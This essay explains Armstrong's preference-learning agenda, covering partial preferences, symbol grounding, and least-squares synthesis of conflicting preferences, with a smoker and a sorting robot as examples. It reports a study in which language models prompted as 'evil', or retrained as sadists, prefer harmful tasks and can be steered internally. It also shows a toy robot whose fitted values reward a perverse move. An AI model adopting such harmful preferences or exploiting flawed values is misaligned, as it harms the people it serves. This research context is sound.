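A learner that has the smoker's answers from calm days and from cravings still has to decide what each answer is evidence of. In Armstrong's agenda, the answers are evidence of her partial preferences. A partial preference is a preference within a person's mental model of the world, between situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich instead of poor, and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. The smoker has one when she sees a colleague run upstairs and imagines doing the same without losing her breath, even if she tells nobody and buys a pack an hour later. Each partial preference also has a weight, its strength relative to her others.

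This definition gets around the proof that behaviour alone fits any reward function, because it uses mental models, which are part of the process that produces behaviour. Two smokers could act identically in every situation and still have different partial preferences. Armstrong accepts that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, a family of views on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between perception and action.

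But the definition is itself a normative assumption. A complete record of the smoker's brain would include the picture of herself on the stairs and the pull of the next cigarette, but it wouldn't show which was a preference and which was a mere urge. Armstrong chooses to count comparisons within mental models as preferences, and acknowledges that nothing about the universe requires anyone to agree.

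This choice has the advantage of separating wants from false beliefs. Armstrong imagines a man who wants to date somebody because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The machine would record "being happy" and "being respected" as his preferences, and would steer him away from the relationship if he were wrong about it. Likewise, if the smoker pictures a cigarette as the way to a calm evening, the calm evening counts as the preference.

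But the choice doesn't exclude the smoker's craving. Armstrong suggests treating gut reactions as subconscious partial preferences, including ones the person disowns, such as a fear of flying. People only half disown some of these reactions. For example, few people want to be paralysed with fear on a roller coaster or to feel perfectly safe on one. The craving therefore enters the data alongside the wish to quit, and how much each should count depends on their weights and on the smoker's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about which preferences to have.

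### Three attempts at a formal definition

Armstrong's *Partial preferences and models* (2019) divides the features of a world into foreground variables $Y$, which the person is thinking about, and background variables $Z$, which she isn't. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the judgement that

$$(y^+, z) \text{ is better than } (y^-, z) \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

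When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, the foreground might contain his tiredness and how he would look to passers-by. Sweden's GDP and the distance to the Voyager 2 spacecraft are in the background. They are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, since a spacecraft about to land on his head would affect his decision. $Z$ therefore includes a person's expectations about what is normal, which are usually incomplete and often wrong. These errors may not matter, since someone who wrongly believes that malaria kills only thousands of people a year can still decide correctly whether to run.

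This definition can't express "$n+1$ people is better than $n$ people", because it compares only two foreground values and that thought ranks a whole series of worlds. The same problem arises when the smoker feels that the fewer cigarettes she smokes, the better. The definition could capture "none is better than three", but it would need a separate preference for every other pair.

Armstrong then tried a preorder, a relation $\le$ between worlds in which every world is at least as good as itself, and if $w_1 \le w_2$ and $w_2 \le w_3$, then $w_1 \le w_3$. A preorder can easily rank worlds by their number of people. Unfortunately, it can also express almost anything else, including branching structures and loops. His examples of loops include the idea that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast.

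Turning such a structure into a utility function $U$ takes an optimisation procedure. It treats the worlds in a loop as equally good, keeps the order of the rest, fixes a scale and a zero point, and then minimises

$$\sum (U(w') - U(w))^2$$

over all pairs of neighbouring worlds. For a simple ranking, this gives equally spaced values. Four worlds in a row get −3, −1, 1 and 3, and three get −2, 0 and 2.

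A reader found that these numbers depend on how finely someone divides up the worlds. Suppose the smoker ranks four evenings by how little she smoked and three other evenings by how well she slept. The evening she smoked least scores 3, and the evening she slept best scores 2. If the worst night's sleep is split into three versions that differ only in the position of one atom, and she very slightly prefers some to others, the sleep ranking has five places and its values run from −4 to 4. The best night's sleep then scores higher than the evening she smoked least. Armstrong replied that each partial preference should represent one mental model in which every step matters equally. A preference about the position of an atom would be a separate one with a tiny weight.

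Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* (2019) narrows the definition again. Let $W$ be the set of all worlds, each with its whole history, and let $X$ be some of them. A partial preference is a one-to-one map $l$ from $X$ to $W$, with the judgement that

$$x \text{ is better than } l(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

The map $l$ changes only the feature the person cares about. For "more people is better", $l$ removes one person from the world. For "fewer cigarettes is better", it adds one cigarette to the day.

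Applying the map repeatedly produces a chain of worlds, each worse than the one before. Suppose the smoker could have up to three cigarettes on an ordinary day but only one on a day with a long flight, which gives her two chains. Armstrong sets the utility difference between two worlds that are $n$ steps apart in a chain of $m$ worlds to $n/(m-1)$, so the best and worst worlds in any chain differ by 1 in utility. With the worst day in each chain set at 0, the values are as follows.

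| Day | No cigarettes | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Long flight | 1 | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

The first cigarette lowers her utility three times as much on the day of the flight as on an ordinary day, only because fewer cigarettes are possible. That difference looks more like a side effect of the scaling than a fact about her. The two zeros are also arbitrary, so the table doesn't show whether she prefers an ordinary day without cigarettes to a flight without them.

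If following the map leads back to the starting world, the worlds form a cycle. For example, a person might prefer mint gum to lemon, lemon to cherry and cherry to mint. Each flavour is then both better and worse than the others, and Armstrong gives all three the same utility.

The map also works for worlds with different limits. A village can hold thousands of people and a civilisation spread across the stars vastly more, so it makes no sense to keep "village" fixed while the population rises to $10^{20}$. In the map, the village's chain ends sooner than the civilisation's.

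Because the map is one-to-one, it can't send apples to both bananas and peaches, so "I prefer apples to both" has to become two partial preferences. Another reader of *Toy model piece #4* pointed out that the new definition is equivalent to a preorder made up only of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong agreed, but thought the map was closer to what people seem to have in their minds. That is a psychological claim, which algebra can't settle, and he had already written that how best to model such thoughts was an empirical question.

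### Questions that bring a preference to mind

At any moment, a person thinks about very few of the things she cares about. A smoker at her desk is not comparing cigarettes with fitness, or one political party with another, but she could do so immediately if somebody asked. Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* (2019) therefore includes among a person's preferences the comparisons she would make if prompted.

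The prompt can be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. It has to be short, and the smoker doesn't have to answer it, only think about it. Her comparison is a function $J(s_1, s_2)$ of two sets of imagined situations. The sign of $J$ shows which set she prefers, and its size is the weight of that preference. If $J$ is 2 when she compares a fit future with a breathless one, it must be −2 when the order is reversed.

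Since not every moment suits reflection, Armstrong extends the period for prompting to about a week. He also requires each prompt to be the first in that period, so that no earlier prompt has influenced the response. A person's basic preferences for the week are all the comparisons that all the possible first prompts would produce. Nobody could collect them all, because only one prompt can come first, so a machine would have to estimate them.

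The length of the period involves a trade-off. Over an hour after dinner, the smoker's evening craving would seem a large part of who she is. Over a year, her moods would average out, but advertisers, friends and the machine itself would have time to change her mind.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking somebody what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely around an average of about 5.5. They depend on whether the question comes in the morning, at midday or in the evening, and on whether it includes the accurate word "handmade". A machine could take the average, give the evening answers more weight because there are fewer of them, or try to find out whether the person's liking for handmade things is deep or passing.

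In practice, the machine could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong suggests that it could still learn from other purchases how this person's valuations vary with time and wording, and use that to correct a single answer. A reader objected that the early answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually trust an opinion more after they have thought about it. The objection is serious in the smoker's case, because a third or fourth question might make her realise that she minds the dependence more than the cost. Armstrong's rule protects her from manipulation but also discards some honest reflection, which it counts only if she has a preference for being reflective.

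A one-step question can still raise a subject the person has never considered. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe of them. He calls such questions a tentative first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give people what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. The answers, however, show only what people think when they first consider the problem.

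A reader, Avturchin, asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them. Armstrong answers in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that they do "a bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. This reply is reasonable when a question is asked in many ways, but with only one or two real answers, the machine would have no pattern to examine.

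Another reader asked what happens when someone prefers an apple today and an orange tomorrow, since $J$ would then be both positive and negative. Armstrong treats this as a conditional preference, which depends on circumstances such as what the person ate yesterday. He allows conditions that a short experience can meet, but is wary of "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to prefer it", because a machine could use that to talk the person into anything. The reader still worried that a formal model will miss more important conditions, since a hidden one is so easy to miss even in a choice between two fruits.

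### Simple and composite answers

Some questions set off a long chain of reasoning. Armstrong gives an example from the Notre-Dame fire, which endangered a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, but there is a 10% chance that all of them would die. To decide whether they should go in, Armstrong considers the relic's age, the millions who might enjoy it, the feelings of believers, the risks firefighters agree to take and the years of life they could lose. He converts the risk to one expected death and concludes, by a narrow margin, that they should stay outside.

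That conclusion is a composite preference. Many partial preferences contribute to it, along with a meta-preference about how to reason. Someone who answers at once has expressed a simple partial preference, with one mental model and one comparison, whether the answer is that no object is worth a human life or that ten lives are a small sacrifice for something millions have worshipped.

The distinction matters because a machine that had already learned Armstrong's love of history and his concern for the firefighters would count both twice if it also recorded his verdict as one preference. Recording the verdict this way would also hide how close the decision was. But the same words can express a simple preference in one person and a composite one in another. When the smoker says "I want to quit", she may be reacting to a single image of herself in hospital or summing up ten years of argument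 with herself. A machine would need to know what she was thinking to tell which.

Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world in which plants are conscious, because people have no experience of them and their mental models are sometimes factually wrong. For example, people often imagine that achieving a great ambition will bring lasting satisfaction, but the satisfaction fades within months. He would also give ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value, so that the machine avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. The designer decides to discount these answers, and a person who is certain about heaven would probably object.

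### Tying thoughts to the world

A machine can use the preference "I'd rather be fit" only if it can work out what "fit" refers to in the world. This is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every unfamiliar symbol is defined only by other symbols.

Armstrong offers a practical test in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). An internal variable $X$ is a symbol for an external variable $x$, within a given set of environments, if knowing $X$ allows somebody to predict $x$ well in those environments. One measure is mutual information,

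$$I(X; x) = H(x) - H(x \mid X),$$

where $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ beforehand and $H(x \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known.

Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell black cats from white dogs, with equal numbers of each. Its output gives one bit about whether the animal is a cat and one bit about whether it is black. Within those pictures, there is no answer to whether the network has learned species or colour. If white cats and black dogs then appear just as often, and the network turns out to respond to colour, its output still gives one bit about colour but none about species.

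According to *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, whether somebody understands a concept depends on how strange her surroundings become. A thermostat goes wrong if its thermometer is left in the sun. A person trying to measure the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, but a clever enough opponent could still fool her too.

If designers choose the variables too freely, the test becomes worthless. Armstrong's *Finding the variables* (2019) gives the example of a guard watching a greenhouse for intruders. A designer could list every state of a nearby waterfall that happened to coincide with the guard's belief that someone was inside, and so "show" that the belief was about the waterfall. To prevent this, the external variable needs a fairly simple definition that makes sense without reference to the guard's brain.

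Choosing the internal variable by how well it predicts is no better. A superintelligence might calculate the state of the smoker's lungs from her nerve signals more accurately than any doctor, but that calculation isn't her idea of her health. *Finding the variables* suggests looking for brain activity connected with how she uses the concept, such as the activity when someone asks whether she feels hot and she answers yes. The correlation then serves as a check on a variable chosen on other grounds. Armstrong warns that the method fails if a machine adjusts either variable to improve the fit.

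This depends heavily on words, and a reader of *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objected that people understand what a cup is by using one long before they can name it. The smoker may likewise have preferences she has never named. For example, the comfort of having something to do with her hands could matter a good deal to her.

### The web of connotations

A concept gets much of its meaning from the things that usually accompany it, which Armstrong calls its web of connotations. For example, cats have paws and give birth to live young. Armstrong suggests that within a century most cats might come from artificial wombs. The connection between cats and live birth would then disappear, but people would still recognise cats.

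"Natural" is less robust. Suppose the smoker wants to quit in a natural way and so refuses nicotine gum. "Natural" usually suggests healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and as long as these properties occur together, she doesn't need to say which she means. Now suppose a company sells an engineered leaf that causes no pollution and is healthier than anything that grows wild, but didn't exist last year. The leaf is natural in some of these senses but not others, so her preference is underdefined.

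Armstrong proposes transferring the preference to the connotations. "Healthy" and "non-polluting" still have fairly clear meanings in a world full of engineered plants, so the machine can pursue those. How well this works depends on why the person held the original preference. Some people who oppose genetic modification object to the technique, and would accept the same plant if a breeder had produced it by ordinary selection. Others are uneasy about anybody redesigning plants that thoroughly, even through selective breeding.

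Armstrong made this the main problem in his later work. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described that work as the centre of the alignment problem. The easy cases he discussed include a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. In harder cases, a person's or a machine's whole picture of what exists has changed, and he said it can be unclear what to do.

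### Dai's question about consciousness

The agenda originally included the claim that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences from familiar situations to every possible universe. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI alignment, replied that he couldn't see how. He values positive conscious experiences, but he cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He thought people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that a machine might learn to do the same if researchers understood what doing philosophy involves.

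Armstrong answered that the difficulty is part of symbol grounding and the web of connotations, not the later step of generalising preferences. He agreed that machine learning couldn't yet handle it.

Reclassifying the problem doesn't make it easier, and the method that works for "natural" may not work for consciousness. In ordinary life, consciousness goes with having a brain, flinching from pain and talking about feelings. If a computer simulation of a person had only some of these features, a machine could follow each connotation separately, as it did with "healthy" and "non-polluting". But Dai values the experience that flinching and talking normally indicate, not the behaviours themselves, so a machine could preserve every outward sign and still lose the experience.

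### Steiner's objections

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, preferred Armstrong's outline to most proposals for learning values but thought it left out the hardest part. To record a partial preference, a machine has to identify both the option a person preferred and the mental model in which she compared the options. Steiner suspected that this requires the machine to interpret people much as they interpret each other, using something like an artificial version of Dennett's intentional stance. A machine that could do that would have solved most of the problem before it began combining preferences.

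Steiner doesn't expect this ability to follow from better prediction. Human values appear at a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A machine trained only to predict will tend to drop to a lower level, where its categories no longer match human ones. One reader replied that different brains also encode the world differently, yet travellers still learn what foreigners value. He answered that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree widely about strange ones, and that travellers can talk to their hosts about values.

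Armstrong largely concedes that the difficulty lies in defining partial preferences, while combining them seems feasible to him. He and Steiner disagree about what to do first. Steiner compares Armstrong's agenda to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. Armstrong thinks a rough design shows which properties of the materials matter, since symbol grounding only needs to be solved well enough to define partial preferences.

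Steiner also objected that a person's utility function exists in the machine's model of her, not in the person. A human body is a collection of atoms, and preferences appear only when somebody describes those atoms in a simplified way. Different descriptions can produce different preferences, so the machine has no "actual preferences" to check its result against. Steiner found this liberating, but he worried about having to start every explanation by saying that humans have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested saying instead that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the machine looks for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

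An approximation needs something to approximate, so Armstrong claims more here than Steiner would allow. Elsewhere, though, Armstrong insists that the utility function is constructed, not discovered, which brings their views much closer. They still differ on how far the brain constrains the construction. If one researcher describes the smoker by her passing moods and another by her long-term plans, Steiner doesn't expect any fact to show which description is right. On Armstrong's definition, evidence about her brain could at least rule out a description that includes comparisons she never makes.

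### Reading preferences from brains

Neuroscientists can measure something related to a partial preference. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, recorded neurons in two macaques while the animals saw cues for the size and probability of a reward, in a task that involved no choice. The neurons' responses still reflected each animal's own preferences, and were equal for two rewards when the animal was indifferent between them. A brain can therefore represent value without making a choice, as Armstrong's definition requires. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) decodes both value and intended choice from groups of monkey neurons, with the aim of building devices that respond to what a user wants.

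Studies of addiction come closer to the smoker's case. In *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards* (2025), people who used cannabis almost daily chose between a fixed sum of money and a number of puffs, from zero to six, while a scanner measured their brain activity. Because the money stayed the same, researchers could attribute changes in the signal to the changing value of the cannabis. The set of options is much like a chain of worlds that differ by one puff. LoFaro, Gueguen and colleagues (2025), in *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, found that the brain's representation of value largely survives opioid addiction but becomes less reliable. If the same is true of nicotine, a scan of the smoker would probably contain a usable but noisier signal.

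Such signals cover only part of the definition. They indicate how much an option is worth to someone but not the mental model behind it, so a strong response to a cigarette could mean pleasure, relief or habit. Researchers also usually identify a value signal by how well it matches people's choices, so consistent mistakes count as value here too. And the signal may not exist beforehand. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, reports that researchers increasingly think people construct value in context, and still disagree about whether every choice involves a single combined value.

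In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things. He therefore proposes using brain signals, including signals of value, to train general-purpose AI models, but acknowledges that researchers have barely explored this for higher mental functions.

### Reading preferences from language models

Researchers can inspect a language model's internal activity far more completely than a brain's. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used their choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then looked for a weighted sum of each model's internal activity that predicted those utilities. On held-out tasks, the predictions correlated with the estimated utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and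 0.94 for Qwen.

The more informative test changed the character the model was playing. When Gemma answered as a helpful assistant, the measure rated harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When Gemma was prompted to be evil, the measure rated harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A similar measure based only on the text of the conversations still rated harmless tasks higher, which suggests that the internal measure tracked how the character valued a task and not just its topic. In another test, adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the changes closely matched the model's new choices. This is nearly a partial preference, because the prompt changed one feature and left the rest alone.

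Gilg and colleagues could also move Gemma's probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99% by pushing the internal activity one way for that task and the opposite way for the other. The same intervention failed on Qwen. The measure carried over only partly between characters. Its predictions for the evil character had a correlation of just 0.24 with that character's utilities, compared with −0.15 when assuming that the evil character shared the assistant's tastes. The measure did not carry over between the ordinary assistant and a version of Qwen retrained as a sadist.

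The work shows that an evaluation inside a system can be found and sometimes altered, but it started from choices, so its findings inherit the ambiguity of those choices. Several unrelated directions in the model's activity also tracked its preferences, at least on tasks like those used in training, and the researchers don't claim to have found a single place where the preferences are stored. Nor does a task's score show which comparison produced it.

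These characters were also invented rather than copied from real people. A faithful simulation of the smoker would be much more useful, because a machine could put each question to a fresh copy and collect thousands of first reactions without influencing the real woman. Designers could check whether the copy gave the same answers as she does, but this match in behaviour wouldn't show that the copy reached its answers through the comparisons that take place in her head.

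## How can conflicting preferences be combined into one utility function?

Once a machine has a list of the smoker's partial preferences, each with a weight, it still has to give every outcome a single number. The obvious method is to score each outcome under each preference, multiply each score by that preference's weight, and add the results. Armstrong starts from this idea in his agenda and expects it to produce compromises, such as an altruist with murderous tendencies doing charity work and playing aggressive online games. But plain addition gave the wrong answer when he tried it on a small example.

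### Why adding the scores fails

*Toy model piece #5* has five outcomes and five preferences, each with a weight of 1. Each preference assigns 1/2 to its better outcome, −1/2 to its worse outcome and 0 to the rest.

| Preference | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A over C | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
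| B over E | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

A and B tie, although the only preference that compares them puts A first. They tie because the person also preferred B to D and E, which nobody compared with A. If the person also preferred B to a sixth outcome, B would rank above A.

Asking a person how A compares with D might not help, because they could work out the answer from "A over B" and "B over D". *Simple and composite partial preferences* treats such an answer as a combination of preferences the machine has already counted.

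Addition also exaggerates the gap between A and C. With only "A over B" and "B over C", the gap is 1. Including "A over C" raises it to 2, even though that preference already follows from the other two. Armstrong argues that a direct preference of weight 1 should reduce a larger gap, because it shows that the person doesn't prefer A to C very strongly.

### Matching the gaps

Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a request for a gap. If a preference of weight 1 compares two outcomes, it asks for their utilities to differ by 1. The machine then looks for the utility function $U$ that comes closest to meeting all the requests, by minimising

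$$E(U) = \sum_i w_i \,\frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{G <_i H} \Big( w_i\big[\hat{U}_i(H) - \hat{U}_i(G)\big] - \big[U(H) - U(G)\big] \Big)^2.$$

Here $G <_i H$ means that preference $i$ ranks $H$ above $G$, $n_i$ is the number of such pairs, $w_i$ is the preference's weight, and $\hat{U}_i$ is a normalised utility function for that preference alone. Armstrong calls $E$ the energy. Statisticians would call the method weighted least squares, which they also use to fit a line to scattered points.

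Only differences in utility matter, so we can set B to 0 in the example. D and E each appear in one preference, which the machine can satisfy exactly by giving them −1. For A and C, it has to minimise

$$(1 - A)^2 + (1 + C)^2 + (1 - A + C)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2A - C = 2$ and $2C - A = -2$, so A is 2/3 and C is −2/3. A now ranks above B. The gap between A and C is 4/3, which lies between the 1 that the direct preference specifies and the 2 that the other two preferences imply. For each of the three preferences, the fitted gap differs from its target by 1/3.

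Any utility function would have to compromise here. *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, a reader's reply to an earlier version of Armstrong's method, proves that a function can match every stated strength exactly only if the strengths sum to zero around every loop. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If "A over C" had a weight of 2, the sum would be zero and the fit would be perfect.

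In the extreme case, preferences form a cycle: someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all with a weight of 1. The three utility gaps have to add up to zero, and the closest fit makes each of them zero, so this rule, like Armstrong's earlier ones, treats the person as indifferent between A, B and C.

With unequal weights, the rule keeps some of the preferences. Suppose the smoker prefers mint gum to lemon with a weight of 2, lemon to cherry with a weight of 1, and cherry to mint with a weight of 1. The rule puts mint 0.6 above cherry and cherry 0.6 above lemon. It keeps the strong preference at a reduced size and reverses both weak ones.

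### Where the new rule can mislead

Least squares can also reverse a preference when there is no cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B with a weight of 1, A to C with a weight of 1 and B to C with a weight of 3. The rule puts B above A by 2/7. This is a larger error than the one Armstrong objected to in addition, which could rank B equal to A even when the person directly prefers A.

The result is reasonable if the weights are accurate, because someone who prefers B to C by 3 and A to C by only 1 ought to prefer B to A. But people are usually better at saying which of two things they prefer than at saying by how much. A designer who trusts the order more than the weights could forbid the machine from reversing any preference that isn't part of a cycle. Armstrong imposed a condition like this in *Toy model piece #1*, where he turned a single preorder into numbers, but the rule for combining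 several preferences doesn't include it.

The result also depends on how the machine records a person's reasons. Suppose the smoker wants to quit for her health and to save money, each with a weight of 2, and her craving for cigarettes has a weight of 3. If the machine records health, money and the pleasure of smoking as separate features of the world, quitting scores 2 + 2 = 4, which is 1 more than smoking.

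Now suppose the machine records all three as preferences between the same two outcomes, "quit" and "smoke". The rule no longer adds her two reasons for quitting together. It treats them as two measurements of one gap, both with the value 2, and averages them with a third measurement of −3. If $d$ is the lead of quitting over smoking, the machine minimises

$$2(2 - d)^2 + 2(2 - d)^2 + 3(3 + d)^2,$$

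which gives $d = -1/7$, so smoking wins narrowly.

Each way of handling her reasons makes sense in some cases. If she is asked the same question twice, her second answer should confirm the first without doubling its weight, but two independent reasons should count for more than one reason does. The machine therefore has to determine whether two answers come from the same mental model, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as one preference.

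### Outcomes that nobody has compared

Two outcomes are linked if a chain of comparisons connects them. Within a linked group, the rule has exactly one solution, except that the same constant can be added to every utility in the group. But the rule doesn't determine how one group compares with another. If the person's only preferences were "A over C" and "B over D", the rule would set A's utility 1 above C's and B's utility 1 above D's, but it wouldn't determine how A compares with B.

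Armstrong fills the gap with a convention that gives every group the same average utility. A and B both get 1/2, C and D both get −1/2, and E, which nobody has compared with anything, gets 0. He chose this convention because the machine has no information that distinguishes the groups. But it also assumes that the groups are equally good on average, which is sometimes implausible.

A reader of *Toy model piece #1* gave the example of someone who thinks more social connection is better when everybody has food, water and shelter. If the same person were living in extreme poverty, they would rather be in a country with a good safety net. Neither preference is between a comfortable world and a poor one. If both have a weight of 1, the convention gives 1/2 to poverty with a safety net and −1/2 to a comfortable but lonely life.

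Armstrong replied that the machine should add a third preference, for having one's needs met over extreme poverty. This works when somebody notices the missing comparison, as anyone would here. It is less reassuring when a machine has to handle millions of preferences about situations no one has examined.

*Categorial preferences and utility functions* points out that the convention's results also depend on how finely the machine divides the world. Adding a near-copy of a bad outcome raises the utility of everything else in its group. Suppose the machine splits D into two nearly identical outcomes, both 1 below B. To keep the group's average at zero, it has to raise B from 1/2 to 2/3, which puts B above A.

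A designer could instead keep every utility function that fits the comparisons. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, studies when a family of utility functions can represent incomplete information about the strength of preferences. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes the set of functions compatible with a person's preferences and examines when that set contains only one function, apart from differences in units. Both approaches show what the person has left undecided, but a machine that has to act may still need a way to choose.

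### A robot with untidy preferences

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tests the whole procedure on an imaginary robot. The robot works in a room for 1,000 time steps, sorting red cubes and blue eggs into bins. A conveyor belt brings the objects in, moves them one square to the right at each step, and eventually carries them out of the room. Sloppy training has left the robot with many separate preferences that don't quite agree.

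A simplified version with whole-number weights shows how the procedure works. For cubes, the robot prefers the correct bin to the wrong bin, the correct bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, each with a weight of 9. It also prefers the floor to the start of the belt, with a weight of 3. It cares less about eggs, so each weight is 3 lower for them, which leaves 6 for each of the three bin preferences and 0 for the preference for the floor over the start of the belt. For both kinds of object, each step to the right along the belt is worse by 1.

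The three bin preferences form the same pattern as A, B and C, so the right bin scores two thirds of their shared weight. With the floor at 0, least squares and the equal-average convention give these utilities for a belt with four squares.

| Object | Right bin | Floor | Wrong bin | On the belt, left to right | Carried out of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 6 | 0 | −6 | −3, −4, −5, −6 | −7 |
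| Blue egg | 4 | 0 | −4 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | −2 |

The values for cubes make sense, but those for eggs on the belt do not. None of the robot's stated preferences rank an egg on the belt above an egg on the floor, yet an egg scores 2 more at the start of the belt than on the floor. Just before the session ends, the robot would therefore gain by moving an egg from the floor to the start of the belt. Sensible values would start at 0 and fall to −4 as the egg left the room.

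The odd values appear because the robot has no preference between the floor and the belt for eggs. The belt and the rest of the room are therefore separate groups, and the convention gives each an average of zero. The belt's left-hand squares have to be positive to balance the negative right-hand ones. A single weak preference for the floor would have linked the two groups and removed the problem, as it did for cubes.

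### Preferences about preferences

The robot might dislike these values, and Armstrong's procedure lets it act on that dislike through meta-preferences. People have meta-preferences too. The smoker may want to be less impulsive, or may wish she didn't enjoy cigarettes. The machine first combines the meta-preferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the ordinary preferences.

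The weight given to a preference can fall to zero but not below it. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* explains why with the example "I'm not worried about my weight". Someone who says this no longer has the goal of being slim, but hasn't adopted the goal of being fat.

Suppose the smoker disowns her craving with a weight of 2, which lowers the craving's weight from 3 to 1. If the machine treats her reasons as separate features, quitting then leads by 3 instead of 1. If it treats them all as preferences between the same two outcomes, quitting leads by 1.4, where smoking had narrowly led before.

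One of the two meta-preferences Armstrong gives the robot is that only preferences about the bins should matter. In the simplified model, its weight of 3 is enough to eliminate both preferences about the belt, which have weights of 3 and 1. Eliminating them also removes the penalty of 7 for losing a cube. A meta-preference can remove a penalty larger than its own weight because it acts on the preferences that produced the penalty rather than on the penalty itself.

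The other meta-preference is that the robot should treat cubes and eggs alike. Its weight of 1 lowers the bin weights for cubes from 9 to 8 and raises those for eggs from 6 to 7. When the machine repeats the least-squares calculation, a correctly sorted cube is worth 5.33 and a correctly sorted egg 4.67. A weight of 1.5 would have made the two values equal.

The first of these meta-preferences removes the strange belt values, but it also leaves nothing to link the belt, or the world outside the room, to the bins. The convention gives those outcomes a utility of 0, the same as the floor, so losing a cube doesn't lower utility. If the right bin were full for the rest of the session, the robot would have no reason to move a cube from the belt to the floor, and might let it roll out of the room. Under the original values, that would have lowered utility by 7.

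This supports an objection from Charlie Steiner, who doubts that people give reliable advice about how to reason. He thinks much of their advice would be disastrous if a machine followed it, and that more layers of such reasoning should make us trust the machine less. He also objects that Armstrong's method collects isolated answers to short questions, without an explicit model of the person that could be used to detect when an answer is out of character. The robot's owner would probably recognise that "only the bins matter" was a careless summary, but the procedure applies it literally.

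Wei Dai made the related objection that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to ordinary preferences than to meta-preferences. That would probably help, but somebody would have to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible, and they could not decide this from the person's own preferences without relying on the meta-preferences in doubt.

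### Preferences about the synthesis

Some meta-preferences are about how to combine preferences. The robot gives slightly different answers when somebody words a question differently, so each of its preferences has a standard deviation as well as an average weight. So far, the procedure has used only the averages. Armstrong supposes that the robot wants uncertain preferences to count for less, and would therefore subtract each preference's standard deviation from its average weight before the machine combines the preferences.

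Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for the cube preferences and 4 for the egg preferences. The weights fall from 8 to 6 for cubes and from 7 to 3 for eggs, which makes a sorted cube worth 4 and a sorted egg worth 2. The machine then takes a weighted average of these values and the original ones, using the weight of the robot's meta-preference and a default weight for the standard procedure.

| Default weight | Value of a sorted cube | Value of a sorted egg | Would the robot sort two cubes or three eggs? |
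|---|---|---|---|
| Far larger than the meta-preference's weight | 5.33 | 4.67 | Eggs |
| Equal to it | 4.67 | 3.33 | Eggs |
| Zero | 4 | 2 | Cubes |

The robot's answers don't determine the default weight, so the designer has to choose it. Only the relative weights of ordinary preferences matter, but the default is weighed against the person's wishes, so the designer's choice directly affects how much those wishes count.

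Letting preferences change the method for combining them also risks circularity. If the machine gave simple preferences more weight, "I want a simple moral system" would gain weight because it is a simple preference. That would strengthen the case for simplicity, which would give the preference still more weight, and so on. "I want my values to be complex" is just as simple, so it would gain weight too, but it would then weaken the case for giving simple preferences, including this one, more weight.

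Armstrong avoids these loops by arranging preferences in levels. Each meta-preference can affect only those below it, so the machine resolves the top level first and works down. Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower ones. For example, if the smoker has a vague wish to follow a formal code of conduct, it need not override her love for a particular person. Preferences about the synthesis can give simple preferences more weight, but they can't require the finished utility function to be simple, because that would refer to the result the machine is still working out.

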